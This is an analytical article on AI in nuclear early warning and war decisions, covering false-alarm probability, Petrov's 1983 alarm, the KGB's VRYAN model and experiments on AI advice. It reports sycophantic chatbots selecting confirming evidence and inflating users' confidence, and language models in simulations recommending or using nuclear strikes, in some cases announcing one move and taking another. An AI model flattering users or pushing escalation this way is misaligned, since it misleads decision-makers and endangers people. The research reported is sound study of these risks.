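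Some warning tools cover threats that produce no missile plume to detect. Erin Dumbacher, whose *Foreign Affairs* article Dnes.bg summarises, worries that an AI-supported intelligence platform could raise a false alarm about an enemy mobilisation or even a dirty-bomb attack. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the US military is bringing AI into "left of launch" work, which means predicting a missile launch and disabling the weapon before it leaves the ground. A leader who acts on such a prediction is, by definition, preempting. The article bases its account on contracts, government documents and commanders' statements, so it is better evidence of where the technology is heading than of what it can do.

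### The false-alarm arithmetic

Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in one quiet period out of 1,000. If the chance of an attack in any one period is 1 in 10,000, an alarm means there is about a 9% chance of an attack. It is easy to confuse this figure with the 99% detection rate.

Over a million periods there would be about 100 attacks, and the detector would catch 99 of them. The other 999,900 periods are quiet, but one in 1,000 of those produces a false alarm, which makes about 1,000. Only 99 of the roughly 1,099 alarms are real. In symbols, let a be the chance of attack before the alarm, h the share of attacks the detector catches, and r its false-alarm rate. After an alarm,

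q = ha / (ha + r(1 − a))

A crisis raises a, the chance of an attack in any given period. If a rises to 1 in 100, a million periods contain 10,000 attacks. The detector catches 9,900 of them and raises 990 false alarms in the quiet periods, so q, the probability that an alarm is real, is 9,900/10,890, or about 91%. The detector's accuracy has not changed, but a leader with a preemption threshold of 0.60 would now strike after an alarm, having held back after the same alarm in peacetime. The leader's decision changes when a reaches about 1 in 660.

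If a detector's alarm multiplies the odds of attack by 990, a leader who put the danger at 1 in 1,000, far too low to justify a war, would put it at about 50% after the alarm. A naval alert meant to deter also makes the other side's next alarm more persuasive, because it raises their estimate of the danger before the alarm sounds.

Nobody can measure a, the chance of an attack in a given period before any alarm. If a period is one day, a value of 1 in 10,000 means an attack about every 27 years, yet no nuclear-armed state has ever suffered a nuclear attack. At 1 in a million a day, the same alarm would imply only about a 0.1% chance that an attack is under way. A leader who receives a percentage from the software also needs to know which value of a it used. If the software has already raised a because of the crisis, a frightened leader who adjusts the percentage upward counts the crisis twice.

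### Too few attacks to learn from

Engineers can measure how often a satellite detects launches by testing it on missile trials, space launches and rockets fired in conventional wars. Even launch detection sometimes fails. Báo Mới reports that American surveillance has missed Russian launches, and that US Secretary of State Marco Rubio blamed a software fault for a recent gap in the missile warnings Ukraine receives.

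Recognising an attack is a different task from noticing a launch, and no nuclear-armed state has ever suffered a nuclear attack. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* puts the amount of training data for nuclear war at zero. A program meant to recognise preparations for an attack has to learn from exercises, alerts and crises, none of which ended in a nuclear attack. Developers can add simulated attacks, but these contain the signs that the developers expect.

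The same shortage limits testing. To be 95% confident that a detector catches at least 99% of attacks, engineers would have to watch it catch about 300 in a row. Days without an attack are easier to find, and about 3,000 of them with no false alarm (a little over eight years) would support a daily false-alarm rate no worse than 1 in 1,000. But most of those days would be peaceful. In a crisis the opponent disperses aircraft and sends submarines to sea, so false alarms would probably become more common just when the leader is most ready to believe them. High overall accuracy proves little, because a program that never raised an alarm would be right 9,999 times in 10,000.

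### A simulated nuclear warning

Researchers have to invent such warnings to study how people respond to them. In *AI-nuclear integration*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tao Burga describes an experiment from his undergraduate thesis. *Tao Burga*, a profile by IAPS, a think tank he later joined, confirms that it was an honours thesis at Brown University. The work dates from about 2024, since the post cites research from that year and he tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

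The 113 participants each read about five invented crises between the United States and North Korea, with one minute and 45 seconds for each. Every crisis came with 25 early-warning indicators, which could be mild, such as no abnormalities, or worrying, such as a sudden near-silence in enemy communications. Participants estimated the chance that North Korea would launch, then chose whether to launch a preemptive nuclear strike. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

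One group saw only the indicators. Two other groups also saw a risk assessment, which they believed came from a language model trained on military and nuclear data. Burga had set the assessments himself in advance. They roughly matched the outcome in all four practice crises for one group, but failed once for the other, giving an absurdly high risk in a calm situation. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked calm, but the assessment gave a 67% chance of attack and recommended a strike.

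Among people whose AI had always been right, 31.4% launched. The rate was 8.8% for people without an AI and 9.1% for people whose AI had failed once.

These percentages fit groups of 35, 34 and 44 people, which would mean 11, 3 and 4 launches. The result therefore depends on very few people's choices, and the true rate behind the 31.4% could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 48%. Still, the gap between the first two groups is wider than chance would usually produce. About two thirds of the people with the always-correct AI did not follow its advice.

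The AI changed decisions in a way that matches the preemption condition. Its estimate of the chance of attack raised participants' own estimates, and Burga could correctly classify 89.2% of the human decisions from participants' estimates alone. The tipping point was about a 61% chance of attack, so participants who adopted the AI's estimate of 67% were above it.

People whose AI had failed once did much better, but the experiment can't show why. They may have learned to check the AI's assessment against the indicators, or they may have stopped paying attention to it. A test in which the AI was right and the indicators were misleading would have distinguished between these explanations and shown whether these people would recognise a real attack.

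The thesis has other limits, most of which Burga states himself. It is unreviewed, 68% of participants reported no relevant expertise, and only 9% had military ties. Nobody received the 67% estimate from a human analyst, so participants may have deferred to the AI as they would to any credible adviser, not because it was a machine. Burga also ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through the task, ten times in each condition. With the always-correct AI, GPT-3.5 launched in 90% of runs and GPT-4 in 40%. Without an AI, neither launched. Both models are long out of date, so these figures are only of historical interest.

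A survey participant who orders a nuclear strike loses nothing. A president would probably be far more reluctant, and would have advisers to argue with. Burga accepts this but also gives reasons why a real leader might defer to an AI system more than a participant would. A real system could weigh thousands of indicators that nobody has time to read, and its users might have years of good experience with it instead of four rounds. The experiment makes it plausible that a bare percentage can outweigh reassuring evidence for some people. Nobody knows how many heads of government would respond the same way.

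### Petrov and the satellite alarm

Burga modelled his fifth crisis on a real alarm. Early on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow, monitoring Oko, the Soviet satellite system for detecting American missile launches. According to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017), he later told the BBC that a siren howled and a red screen showed the word "launch". The computers then showed five intercontinental missiles approaching. Relations with Washington were very bad, and Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people. According to RFE/RL, Petrov's orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command. He had about ten minutes, and he judged it a false alarm.

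According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, Stanislav Petrov's main reason for judging the warning false was that he expected the United States to open a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also doubted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual. The radar could only have picked up the missiles some minutes later, so the lack of a detection was weak evidence at first but became stronger as time passed.

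Petrov was asking how often a real attack would produce this particular alarm. An example with invented numbers illustrates his reasoning. It uses the detector from the earlier calculation and a crisis in which the chance of attack is already 1 in 100. If only one real attack in fifty would begin with so few missiles, while false alarms usually show only a few, q falls from 91% to about 17%.

Petrov was unusually well placed to doubt the alarm. Russia Matters describes him as the deputy head of a department of combat algorithms who spent most of his time refining Oko's software. Because his doubt came from knowing the system, it was closer to calibrated reliance than to algorithm aversion. RallyPoint's *Stanislav Petrov*, a repost of an encyclopedia article, attributes the alarm to sunlight on high clouds that happened to line up with the satellites' orbits.

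No one can know whether Stanislav Petrov's decision prevented a nuclear war, though the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* repeats the common view that it did. Petrov had no power to launch anything. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review for the White House by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, concluded that probably no more than three Soviet political leaders had that power. They might have doubted the alarm too, but they would have received a report of an attack without knowing the software as Petrov did, and in most circumstances they would have had no more than ten minutes to decide.

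The Stanley Center argues that automation bias might make an officer in Petrov's position today less willing to question the machine. This is plausible, though the evidence for it comes from people with much less at stake. But Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that nuclear-armed states have since built their systems so that no single person ends up in that position.

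Petrov's reasoning was sound, but it could have failed against an enemy who fired only a few missiles to kill the Soviet leadership before the main attack. No nuclear attack has followed any of these warnings, so although there are many reasons to admire officers who doubt an alarm, there is no historical example of what happens when such an officer is wrong.

### Operation RYAN and the KGB's computer

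Petrov stopped his alarm from going further. The results of another Soviet computer program reportedly went to the Politburo, the country's ruling committee, once a month.

In 1981 the Soviet intelligence services went on alert for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. They collected those signs through a programme called RYAN, according to a CIA study (1997). The Advisory Board's review, partly declassified in 2015, gives the fullest description of the accompanying computer model, VRYAN, whose name was a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The KGB, the Soviet security service, developed the model in the 1970s and started running it in 1979, after telling the Politburo that it could no longer assess the balance of power without such a model.

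About 200 KGB employees supplied data to the model, which held 40,000 weighted items on military, political and economic strength. The state planners provided secret figures on the budget, the labour force and currency reserves. The model set the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. The experts considered 70 comfortable and 60 safe. By 1984 the score had dropped to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leadership that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

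VRYAN measured Soviet power relative to American power, not the likelihood of an attack. KGB analysts treated a falling score as a sign that an attack was more likely because they assumed the United States might strike first if it gained decisive superiority. If that assumption was wrong, adding more data to the model, such as figures on currency reserves, could not correct it. The designers also had no nuclear war to learn from, and they reportedly chose the factors that Soviet experts believed had decided the Second World War.

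Assurances can do little to change the output of a model like this. If Washington had promised not to attack, the ratio of the two countries' strength would hardly have changed. This is an inference, since the Board never saw the individual data items and some of them were political. But a score of relative power cannot by itself distinguish a strong opponent that intends to attack from one that doesn't.

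The model may have been right about how much the Soviet Union would lose if it were struck first. American simulations of the same period suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war plans required. Soviet leaders therefore had good reason to think that the loss, L, would be disastrous, but they misjudged how likely an attack was.

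How much the score influenced Soviet leaders is uncertain. The Board found no link between VRYAN and military plans, and no sign that the Politburo had prepared a response to a low score. It suspected that the model appealed to leaders because it looked scientific and nearly all of them had trained as engineers. The review also contains a claim that the Soviet Union would have attacked within weeks of the score falling below 40, but adjacent passages remain secret. No reported score fell that low, so the claim was never tested.

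In early 1981 the KGB used a computer program to prepare an estimate that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War, according to the copy of the CIA study held by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation. The intelligence alert followed that year, and the estimate may have contributed to it. But Soviet officials had other reasons to be afraid, including a new American president who was building up his forces and talking tough, so the estimate may have confirmed a fear they already had.

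Historians also disagree about how real the fear was. In 1984 American intelligence agencies dismissed Soviet talk of war as propaganda. The Board later reviewed hundreds of documents, interviewed more than 75 officials and concluded that key Soviet leaders had been sincere. It cited the heightened alert of Soviet air forces in Germany and Poland during Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Documents at the National Security Archive suggest that other leaders were only "rattling their pots and pans" to keep new American missiles out of Western Europe, so both accounts could be true of different people.

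Even the computer's location is uncertain. According to the National Security Archive, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who defected to Britain, said there was one in the Soviet defence ministry, while the Board describes a KGB system. The case deserves attention despite these gaps because the people receiving the output could have ordered a nuclear war. They held back even though, for years, they had a worsening score, a doctrine that favoured striking first and a real fear of attack.

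### How better warning could calm a leader

People misjudge these dangers without machines too. In 1984, American analysts insisted that the Soviet leaders weren't afraid, explaining away evidence that they were. A warning system therefore only has to be better than the human process it joins, and there are good reasons to think some could be.

*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out the optimists' argument that AI could make early warning more accurate, with fewer false alarms and fewer missed attacks. Missing fewer attacks also helps deterrence, because an opponent who expects detection has less hope of a successful surprise attack. A good detector is also useful when it gives no warning. Suppose a crisis has raised the chance of attack to 1 in 100 and the detector from the earlier calculation shows nothing. The chance falls to about 1 in 9,900, and a leader who trusts the detector can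 wait.

Combining sensors helps even more. If one detector raises an alarm in that crisis, q is 91%, but it drops back to about 9% if a second, equally good and fully independent detector shows nothing. Engineers reportedly fixed the fault behind Petrov's alarm this way, by checking the satellites against another one in a different orbit. Agahi describes ways AI could extend the idea, such as comparing the heat from a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or looking for odd patterns in sensor readings that suggest broken equipment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence.

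Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear and AI policy in the US government, told ChinaTalk that "AI has to be throughout" the nuclear command system, except in the decision to use the weapons. Vaddi agrees that a president needs the best information available. He thinks faster detection might also give the president some extra minutes to think, but he warns of new kinds of failure.

The calculation requires the sensors to be independent. If two detectors share software or training data, the same unusual cloud can fool both, and the second alarm adds almost no evidence. Burga raises this problem for AI systems in particular, since several systems could appear to an operator to agree independently when one has passed its error to the rest.

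Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, in *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019), note that automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer, but that users of a poorly designed early-warning system could be unable to see how it works. The comparison with airliners is only partly encouraging, because airlines have improved their automation by studying very large numbers of flights and many accidents, while designers of early-warning systems have only a few false alarms and no attacks to study.

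Reducing the number of false alarms also makes each remaining false alarm more convincing. The table gives q after an alarm from a detector that catches 99% of attacks.

| False-alarm rate | q if the chance of attack was 1 in 10,000 | q if it was 1 in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% | 99.9% |

In a crisis, the better detector is safer. A leader with a threshold of 0.60 would strike on any of these alarms, so cutting the false alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 prevents 99% of the wars that false alarms would cause. In peacetime, the effect is mixed. The worst detector in the table never leads this leader to attack, because its alarms are so often false. The best one does, even though about one in eleven of its alarms is false. A real leader would presumably check further before starting a nuclear war, but a better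 detector would give them more reason to think checking was a waste of time.

All of this assumes that the sensors work. The US Space Force is building a new network of missile-warning satellites, with 42 in orbit by May 2026 and 154 planned. An internal report from January, which Bloomberg obtained, warned of a "high probability" that serious defects would be discovered only after launch, according to The Straits Times' *US Space Force missile alert satellites at risk of critical defects*. The agency in charge had already paused the programme in 2025 to address some of these concerns. Software that combines many sensors can discount one faulty satellite if the others are sound, but a defect shared by the whole fleet would produce wrong readings that agree with one another.

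## Machine forecasts and the expectation of winning

A leader who does not fear attack may still start a war because they expect to win it. Forecasts of victory, casualties and cost affect C, the loss the leader expects if the opponent carries out its threat. C is an average over winning and losing, so a forecast can change C without changing p, the leader's estimate of the chance that the opponent will fight.

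Suppose the neighbour does fight for the disputed island. A leader who wins keeps a prize worth 10, and one who loses suffers a defeat that costs 70. The fighting itself costs another 10 either way. If v is the leader's believed chance of winning, then

C = 10 + 70(1 − v) − 10v = 80(1 − v)

At v = 0.50, C is 40, as in the original example. As v rises, the threat has to be more credible to work.

| Believed chance of winning, v | Expected loss from a fight, C | Credibility needed to deter |
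| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 40 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 0.56 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

A leader who believes p = 0.30 holds back at v = 0.50 and attacks once v passes about 0.71. The leader believes the threat as much as before but now thinks the neighbour would probably lose.

If a leader expects a short war with light losses, even a threat they fully believe may fail to deter them. Suppose planning software lowers the expected losses from the fighting from 10 to 2 and estimates v at 0.95. A war is then worth 9.5 − 3.5 − 2 = +4 on average, which is better than not attacking, so the leader attacks even if p = 1.

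### Optimism as a cause of war

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that leaders usually go to war because they expect too much from it. *The Paradoxes of War*, Lehmann's review of the book's 2025 edition, quotes Blainey's finding that most nations entered wars with "an unjustified degree of optimism", each side expecting victory. According to the Hoover Institution, Blainey based this finding on three centuries of warfare. He concluded that war is highly likely when two nations disagree deeply and both expect an easy win, and unlikely when neither is confident or both expect long fighting. Lehmann adds the example of Vladimir Putin, who expected his 2022 invasion of Ukraine to be over in weeks.

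This evidence has an obvious weakness, because historians of war study the occasions when leaders fought, and optimistic leaders who didn't fight leave less of a record. Leaders who have decided to fight also have reasons to sound confident. But the logic of Blainey's argument is clear. Fearon, in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), showed that under very broad conditions two rational states have some settlement that both prefer to a risky and costly fight. Over-optimism can keep leaders from seeing that settlement.

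Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and a war would cost each of them 10. Each expects 40 from fighting, so any division that gives both more than 40 is better than war. If a forecasting tool then raises one leader's estimated chance of victory to 75% while the other side still believes the odds are even, the first leader will accept no less than 65 and the second no less than 40. Their demands add up to 105, so no division of the territory can satisfy both.

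Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), point out that incompatible demands alone do not explain war, and they model how such demands could lead rational states to fight. A state that doesn't know whether its opponent is strong or weak can secure peace with a generous offer, or it can offer less and risk a refusal. Suppose a strong opponent would win 70% of the time and a weak one 40%, and each side would lose a tenth of the prize's value by fighting. In their model, the smaller offer is the better choice unless the chance that the opponent is strong exceeds 60%. If software lowers the state's estimate of that chance from 70% to 50%, the state switches to the smaller offer. A strong opponent refuses it, and the two go to war although both would have preferred the generous deal.

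Mark Fey and Kris Ramsay argued in 2007 that mutual optimism cannot cause war between rational states. In their models, either side could keep the peace on its own, and war never happened. Slantchev and Tarar reply convincingly that no state can impose peace on an opponent who would do better by fighting. They also describe a less rational route to war, in which a leader is sure of being stronger and thinks the opponent cannot see it, so nothing the opponent does changes the leader's mind.

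AI could make that attitude easier to hold. A neighbour's readiness to fight ought to make a leader wonder what the neighbour knows. A leader with an expensive forecasting system could instead assume that the neighbour has worse software, and so take its readiness as a sign of ignorance rather than resolve. Nobody has tested whether leaders reason this way.

In a study published in 2006, Dominic Johnson and colleagues used a wargame with 200 players to test the link between confidence and attack. Players who went to war had ranked themselves 60th on average, compared with 75th for those who avoided war. Accurate self-rankings would average about 100th, so the peaceful players were overconfident too. Players who ranked themselves higher also tended to end the game worse off. Men were more overconfident than women, but within each sex, testosterone levels did not predict how well players expected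 to do.

The experiment shows that confidence and aggression are correlated in a game, but it cannot establish that one causes the other because the researchers did not assign confidence at random. People who enjoy fighting may also tend to think well of themselves. Presidents, unlike the players, have staffs to restrain them, though this may help less than it should. *Fortune Favours the Bold*, which uses a computer model of rival states to study overconfidence, notes that these biases seem to get worse in groups, organisations and states.

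Van Evera observes in *What Were They Thinking?*, lecture notes on the causes of war, that false pessimism about defending oneself can also cause war, since a leader who expects to lose by waiting may strike first.

### What a single figure leaves out

A forecast of victory combines many judgements. Slantchev and Tarar list the balance of forces, the quality and morale of the troops, the length of the war, the behaviour of allies and enemies, and how long the economy and population could sustain the effort. A planning tool can reduce these judgements to one percentage, and small errors in each can add up to a large error in the forecast.

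Suppose taking the island requires six independent conditions to hold, and the software gives each a 95% chance. Multiplying these gives v = 0.74, and a leader with p = 0.30 attacks. If each chance is really 85%, v is 0.38 and the same leader should not attack. Few people could say whether an ally's neutrality is 95% or 85% certain. A leader who sees only "74%" will not notice that the decision depends on that difference, or that one of the six conditions is what the neighbour has threatened to change.

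A figure can also be wrong because the forecaster is overconfident. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it rates at 75% happen about 75% of the time. If a tool gives 75% for victories that happen only 55% of the time, the error raises the credibility needed for deterrence from 0.22 to 0.33. Distinguishing that tool from a well-calibrated one would take the results of roughly thirty comparable wars. A language model will give a percentage for almost any question, and readers cannot tell from its wording whether a record of tested forecasts supports the number.

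Even a tool with no average bias can mislead a leader who uses it to choose among plans. Suppose it assesses five plans that each have a 50% chance of success, and its estimate for each is independently 25 points too high or too low, with equal probability. In 31 cases out of 32, the tool will rate at least one plan at 75%. A leader who picks the highest-rated plan will then expect a 75% chance of success when the real chance is still 50%.

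### Sycophancy and the user's certainty

Sycophancy could raise v even if everything the assistant says is true. Suppose a leader who puts the chance of winning at 50% asks an assistant for successful past landings that resemble the plan, and it finds one. The leader thinks such a precedent is twice as likely to exist if the plan is sound, so the odds of winning go from 1:1 to 2:1. A second precedent raises them to 4:1, or v = 0.80, and a leader with p = 0.30 now attacks. But the leader's belief should have stayed at 50%, because the leader asked only for successes and the assistant would have found some for a bad plan as well.

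Batista and Griffiths (2026) model this trap mathematically in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. If a perfectly rational person sees examples chosen to fit their guess and mistakes them for independent evidence, they become more confident in the guess. Averaged over all the guesses people might start with, they get no closer to the truth.

They then tested the idea on 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule that produced them, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 then gave them another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but someone who guessed "increases by two" could see 8, 10, 12 and think the guess was right. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences.

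| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random, ignoring the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one the researchers had told to confirm people's guesses. Praise seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples, since 11.8% of people with a flattering chatbot found the rule. But the ordinary chatbot raised confidence only slightly, and every group used a chatbot, so the experiment cannot show that people would have done better alone. The large fall in confidence in the random group is also less certain than it looks, because 16% of that group never gave a final rating.

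A larger experiment points the other way. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) recruited 1,510 American adults in March 2026 and gave each ten decisions from a set of thirty that included investments, forecasts and moral choices. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes, starting from a message that mentioned their leaning. The chatbots ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o.

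The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, as 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's existing leaning. Yet talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 of a standard deviation, a measure of how much choices normally vary. On questions with a correct answer, errors shrank by 0.12 of a standard deviation. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

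A version instructed to make users feel confident in their leaning raised the supporting share to 77%. This chatbot did not moderate users' choices, but it did not make them more extreme than having no chatbot did. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable. The ordinary version was about as sycophantic as the average of 54 other models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested, so their main result does not depend on an unusually frank chatbot.

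The two papers describe an earlier experiment by Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) differently, though both descriptions can be true. Batista and Griffiths cite it as finding that short conversations with a sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard models had no effect, and that the shifts came from models altered to be more or less sycophantic.

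Differences in how much contrary information users saw may also explain why the newer experiments disagree. In the number game, people learned only from sequences the chatbot selected, which usually fitted their guess. In the decision experiment, more than a third of the considerations opposed the user's leaning, and the benefit vanished when that share fell to less than a quarter. If this explanation is right, an assistant helps a leader as long as it raises enough objections. Leaders partly control how many it raises through the questions they ask.

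Conlon and Schwardmann's result should reduce worry about sycophancy, but it comes from people with little invested in their first answer, whereas a leader may have promised for years to take the island. Participants also became more certain of their final choice, by 0.12 to 0.14 of a standard deviation, whether or not the question had a correct answer. That added certainty is good when the choice is better, but it could weaken deterrence. A leader who feels surer after consulting a machine may pay less attention to a threat that arrives the next day, though neither experiment tested this.

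### *The Prompt War* and what counts as a reason to fight

An assistant that recommends a course of action has to weigh the chance of winning against the downsides. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) measured how a language model does this. He had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini play a national leader in five scenarios, ranging from a preemptive war to the defence of a partner. He varied seven features in each scenario, ran all 128 combinations a hundred times, and asked for a score from 0 (definitely not invade) to 100 (definitely invade). The average score across the 64,000 answers was 35.

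| Change in the scenario | Average change in the score |
| --- | --- |
| Domestic support rises from 25% to 65% | +25.6 |
| Chance of quick victory rises from 30% or less to 70% or more | +22.9 |
| International condemnation goes from limited to universal | −8.9 |
| Own military deaths rise from 1,000 or fewer to 10,000 or more | −7.6 |
| Economic loss rises from 2% of GDP or less to 5% or more | −6.5 |
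| Civilian deaths rise from 5,000 or fewer to 10,000 or more | −5.7 |

The seventh feature, a closing window of opportunity, made little difference overall. According to Chupilkin's abstract, costs have around half the effect of victory or domestic support. In his own figures, each cost has a smaller effect, between 22% and 39% of either. The four costs together subtract about 29 points, which is more than victory or support adds alone but much less than the two add together. The comparison also depends on the values he chose, because going from probable defeat to probable victory is a bigger change than a doubling of civilian deaths.

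If the neighbour's threats led an assistant with these weights to predict that the landing would probably fail, the score would drop by about 23 points. If they led it to predict a successful landing that killed ten thousand of the leader's soldiers, the score would drop by about 8. A neighbour who threatens to sink the fleet would therefore do better to stress that the invasion would fail than that it would kill many soldiers. Universal condemnation and a severe economic loss from sanctions would together lower the score by about 15 points on average, while strong domestic support would raise it by about 26. The leader's own side supplies the description of public opinion, so a leader eager to invade could easily get the desired answer by overstating that support.

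Costs lowered scores more when victory looked likely. High military deaths took off 10.4 points, compared with 4.8 when victory looked unlikely. This is somewhat reassuring, though part of the difference may arise because scores were already low when victory was unlikely and had little room to fall. The experiment also contains no threat in the usual sense. The model received casualties and condemnation as analysts' projections, so it never had to judge whether an opponent would carry out a threat.

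The pattern is much less general than Chupilkin suggests. He tried four other models on one scenario, based on a war over spheres of influence, and calls the results "remarkably consistent", but their average scores ran from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A high chance of victory lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's willingness to invade by 7.7 points, and for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, universal condemnation mattered more than victory or support. All five models are out of date, but the results still show that a leader's choice of assistant can determine how much an opponent's threat counts. Neither the leader nor the opponent is likely to know how much weight the assistant gives each factor.

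The same model can also give different advice when asked the same question twice. In the main experiment, repeated answers to an identical scenario varied more when victory was likely and support was high, the conditions that favour attack. A leader who asks only once gets a single number and doesn't see this variation.

### When a forecast makes a leader less sure

Because false optimism can make a threat fail, a good forecast that corrects it can make the threat work. Suppose an overconfident leader puts the chance of winning, v, at 0.90 and the chance that the neighbour will fight at 0.50. The threat needs a credibility of 0.56 to deter the leader, so it fails. An independent forecast then puts the chance of winning at 0.50. If the leader gives the forecast half the weight, v falls to 0.70 and the threshold drops to 0.29, so the threat works even though the neighbour has done nothing new.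 If both governments had access to equally good forecasts, their estimates would also move closer together, which would reduce the disagreement that Blainey blamed for wars.

The sycophancy experiments offer some evidence that machines can do this. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot moved people away from their first leanings even while agreeing with them, and people who used AI weekly moved more than others. In Batista and Griffiths' number game, people shown sequences chosen without regard to their guess discovered the rule five times as often as those using the ordinary chatbot. Most of them still never found the rule, but many stopped believing the wrong one. That much doubt could be enough to deter a leader who is close to ordering an invasion.

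Leaders have ignored good forecasts before. In 1897 and 1898 Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker, published six volumes predicting that an industrial war would be long and murderous, with armies dug in along enormous fronts. An English translation followed in 1899. Military experts expected short wars, and policymakers in 1914 ignored Bloch, as Lehmann recounts from Blainey's book. Bloch was outside government, which made him independent but also easy to ignore. An AI forecast from a government's own planning system would be harder to ignore. But it would be less independent, because the staff who run the system would choose its assumptions, and they usually know what the leader hopes to hear.

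Accurate forecasts can also weaken deterrence. A cautious leader who learns that an attack really would succeed nine times in ten becomes harder to deter. Better forecasting protects states whose opponents underestimate their strength, but it leaves states that have survived by bluffing more open to attack.

### What forecasting tournaments can measure

Forecasting tournaments are the natural way to test whether a machine deserves this kind of trust. Competitors give probabilities for many questions with fixed deadlines, and organisers score the answers. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) and averages the results across all questions. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Over hundreds of questions, the scores can show who is accurate and well calibrated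 on questions of that kind.

Tournament scores are much less informative about rare wars. Suppose a tournament asks whether each of 1,000 pairs of rival states will go to war within a year, and five do. A competitor who gives every pair a 0% chance scores 0.005, which looks superb. A far better forecaster, who gives 20% to 25 pairs, including all five that go to war, and 0% to the rest, scores 0.004. Only the second forecaster gives useful warning, but the difference of 0.001 would be too small to notice in an average dominated by questions about elections and share prices.

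The leader's question, whether the fleet will win if it sails, is harder still because it is conditional. Organisers can score the forecast only if the fleet sails. When a forecast of defeat persuades a leader to stay at home, nobody finds out whether it was right, so a machine whose forecasts had prevented several disastrous wars would have no record to prove it.

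## What language models recommend in a crisis

Unlike a forecast, a recommendation proposes what the leader should do. An adviser can steer that decision without lying, by choosing which options to list, how to order them, and what argument to give for each.

Suppose the leader puts the chance that the neighbour will fight at p = 0.30, and doing nothing is worth 0. Invading the island would gain 10 if the neighbour backs down and lose 40 if it fights, so it is worth −5 on average. The limited raid would gain 6 or lose 10, so it is worth 1.2. Talks would bring a certain gain of 2, so a leader who compares all three chooses talks. If the adviser leaves talks off the list, the leader chooses the raid. Putting talks last can have the same effect, because a busy leader may take the first option that beats doing nothing. The adviser can also change the choice by adding that the neighbour has always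 backed down before. If that lowers the leader's p to 0.05, the invasion is worth 7.5 and becomes the best of the three.

According to *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, leaders tend to fixate on the first ideas they hear, and many of the most dangerous American options in the Cuban Missile Crisis came up in its frantic early days. A language model that drafts the first list of options could therefore have a lot of influence, even if nobody thinks of it as an adviser. Its influence depends on what it recommends and whether people adopt the recommendation, and researchers know far more about what models recommend than about whether people adopt it.

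### Three models in 21 nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear-armed superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Payne based the two states loosely on the Cold War rivals, giving one better nuclear forces and the other a larger army.

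On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a score but showed the models only descriptions in words. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game outright.

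News accounts disagree about whether the study's most quoted figure, 95%, refers to nuclear threats or nuclear use. Payne gives the same figure for both. Both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). Payne also reports tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets, in 95% of games. However, he counted every action above a certain score as tactical use, including two that were threats against cities. He records three occasions when a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

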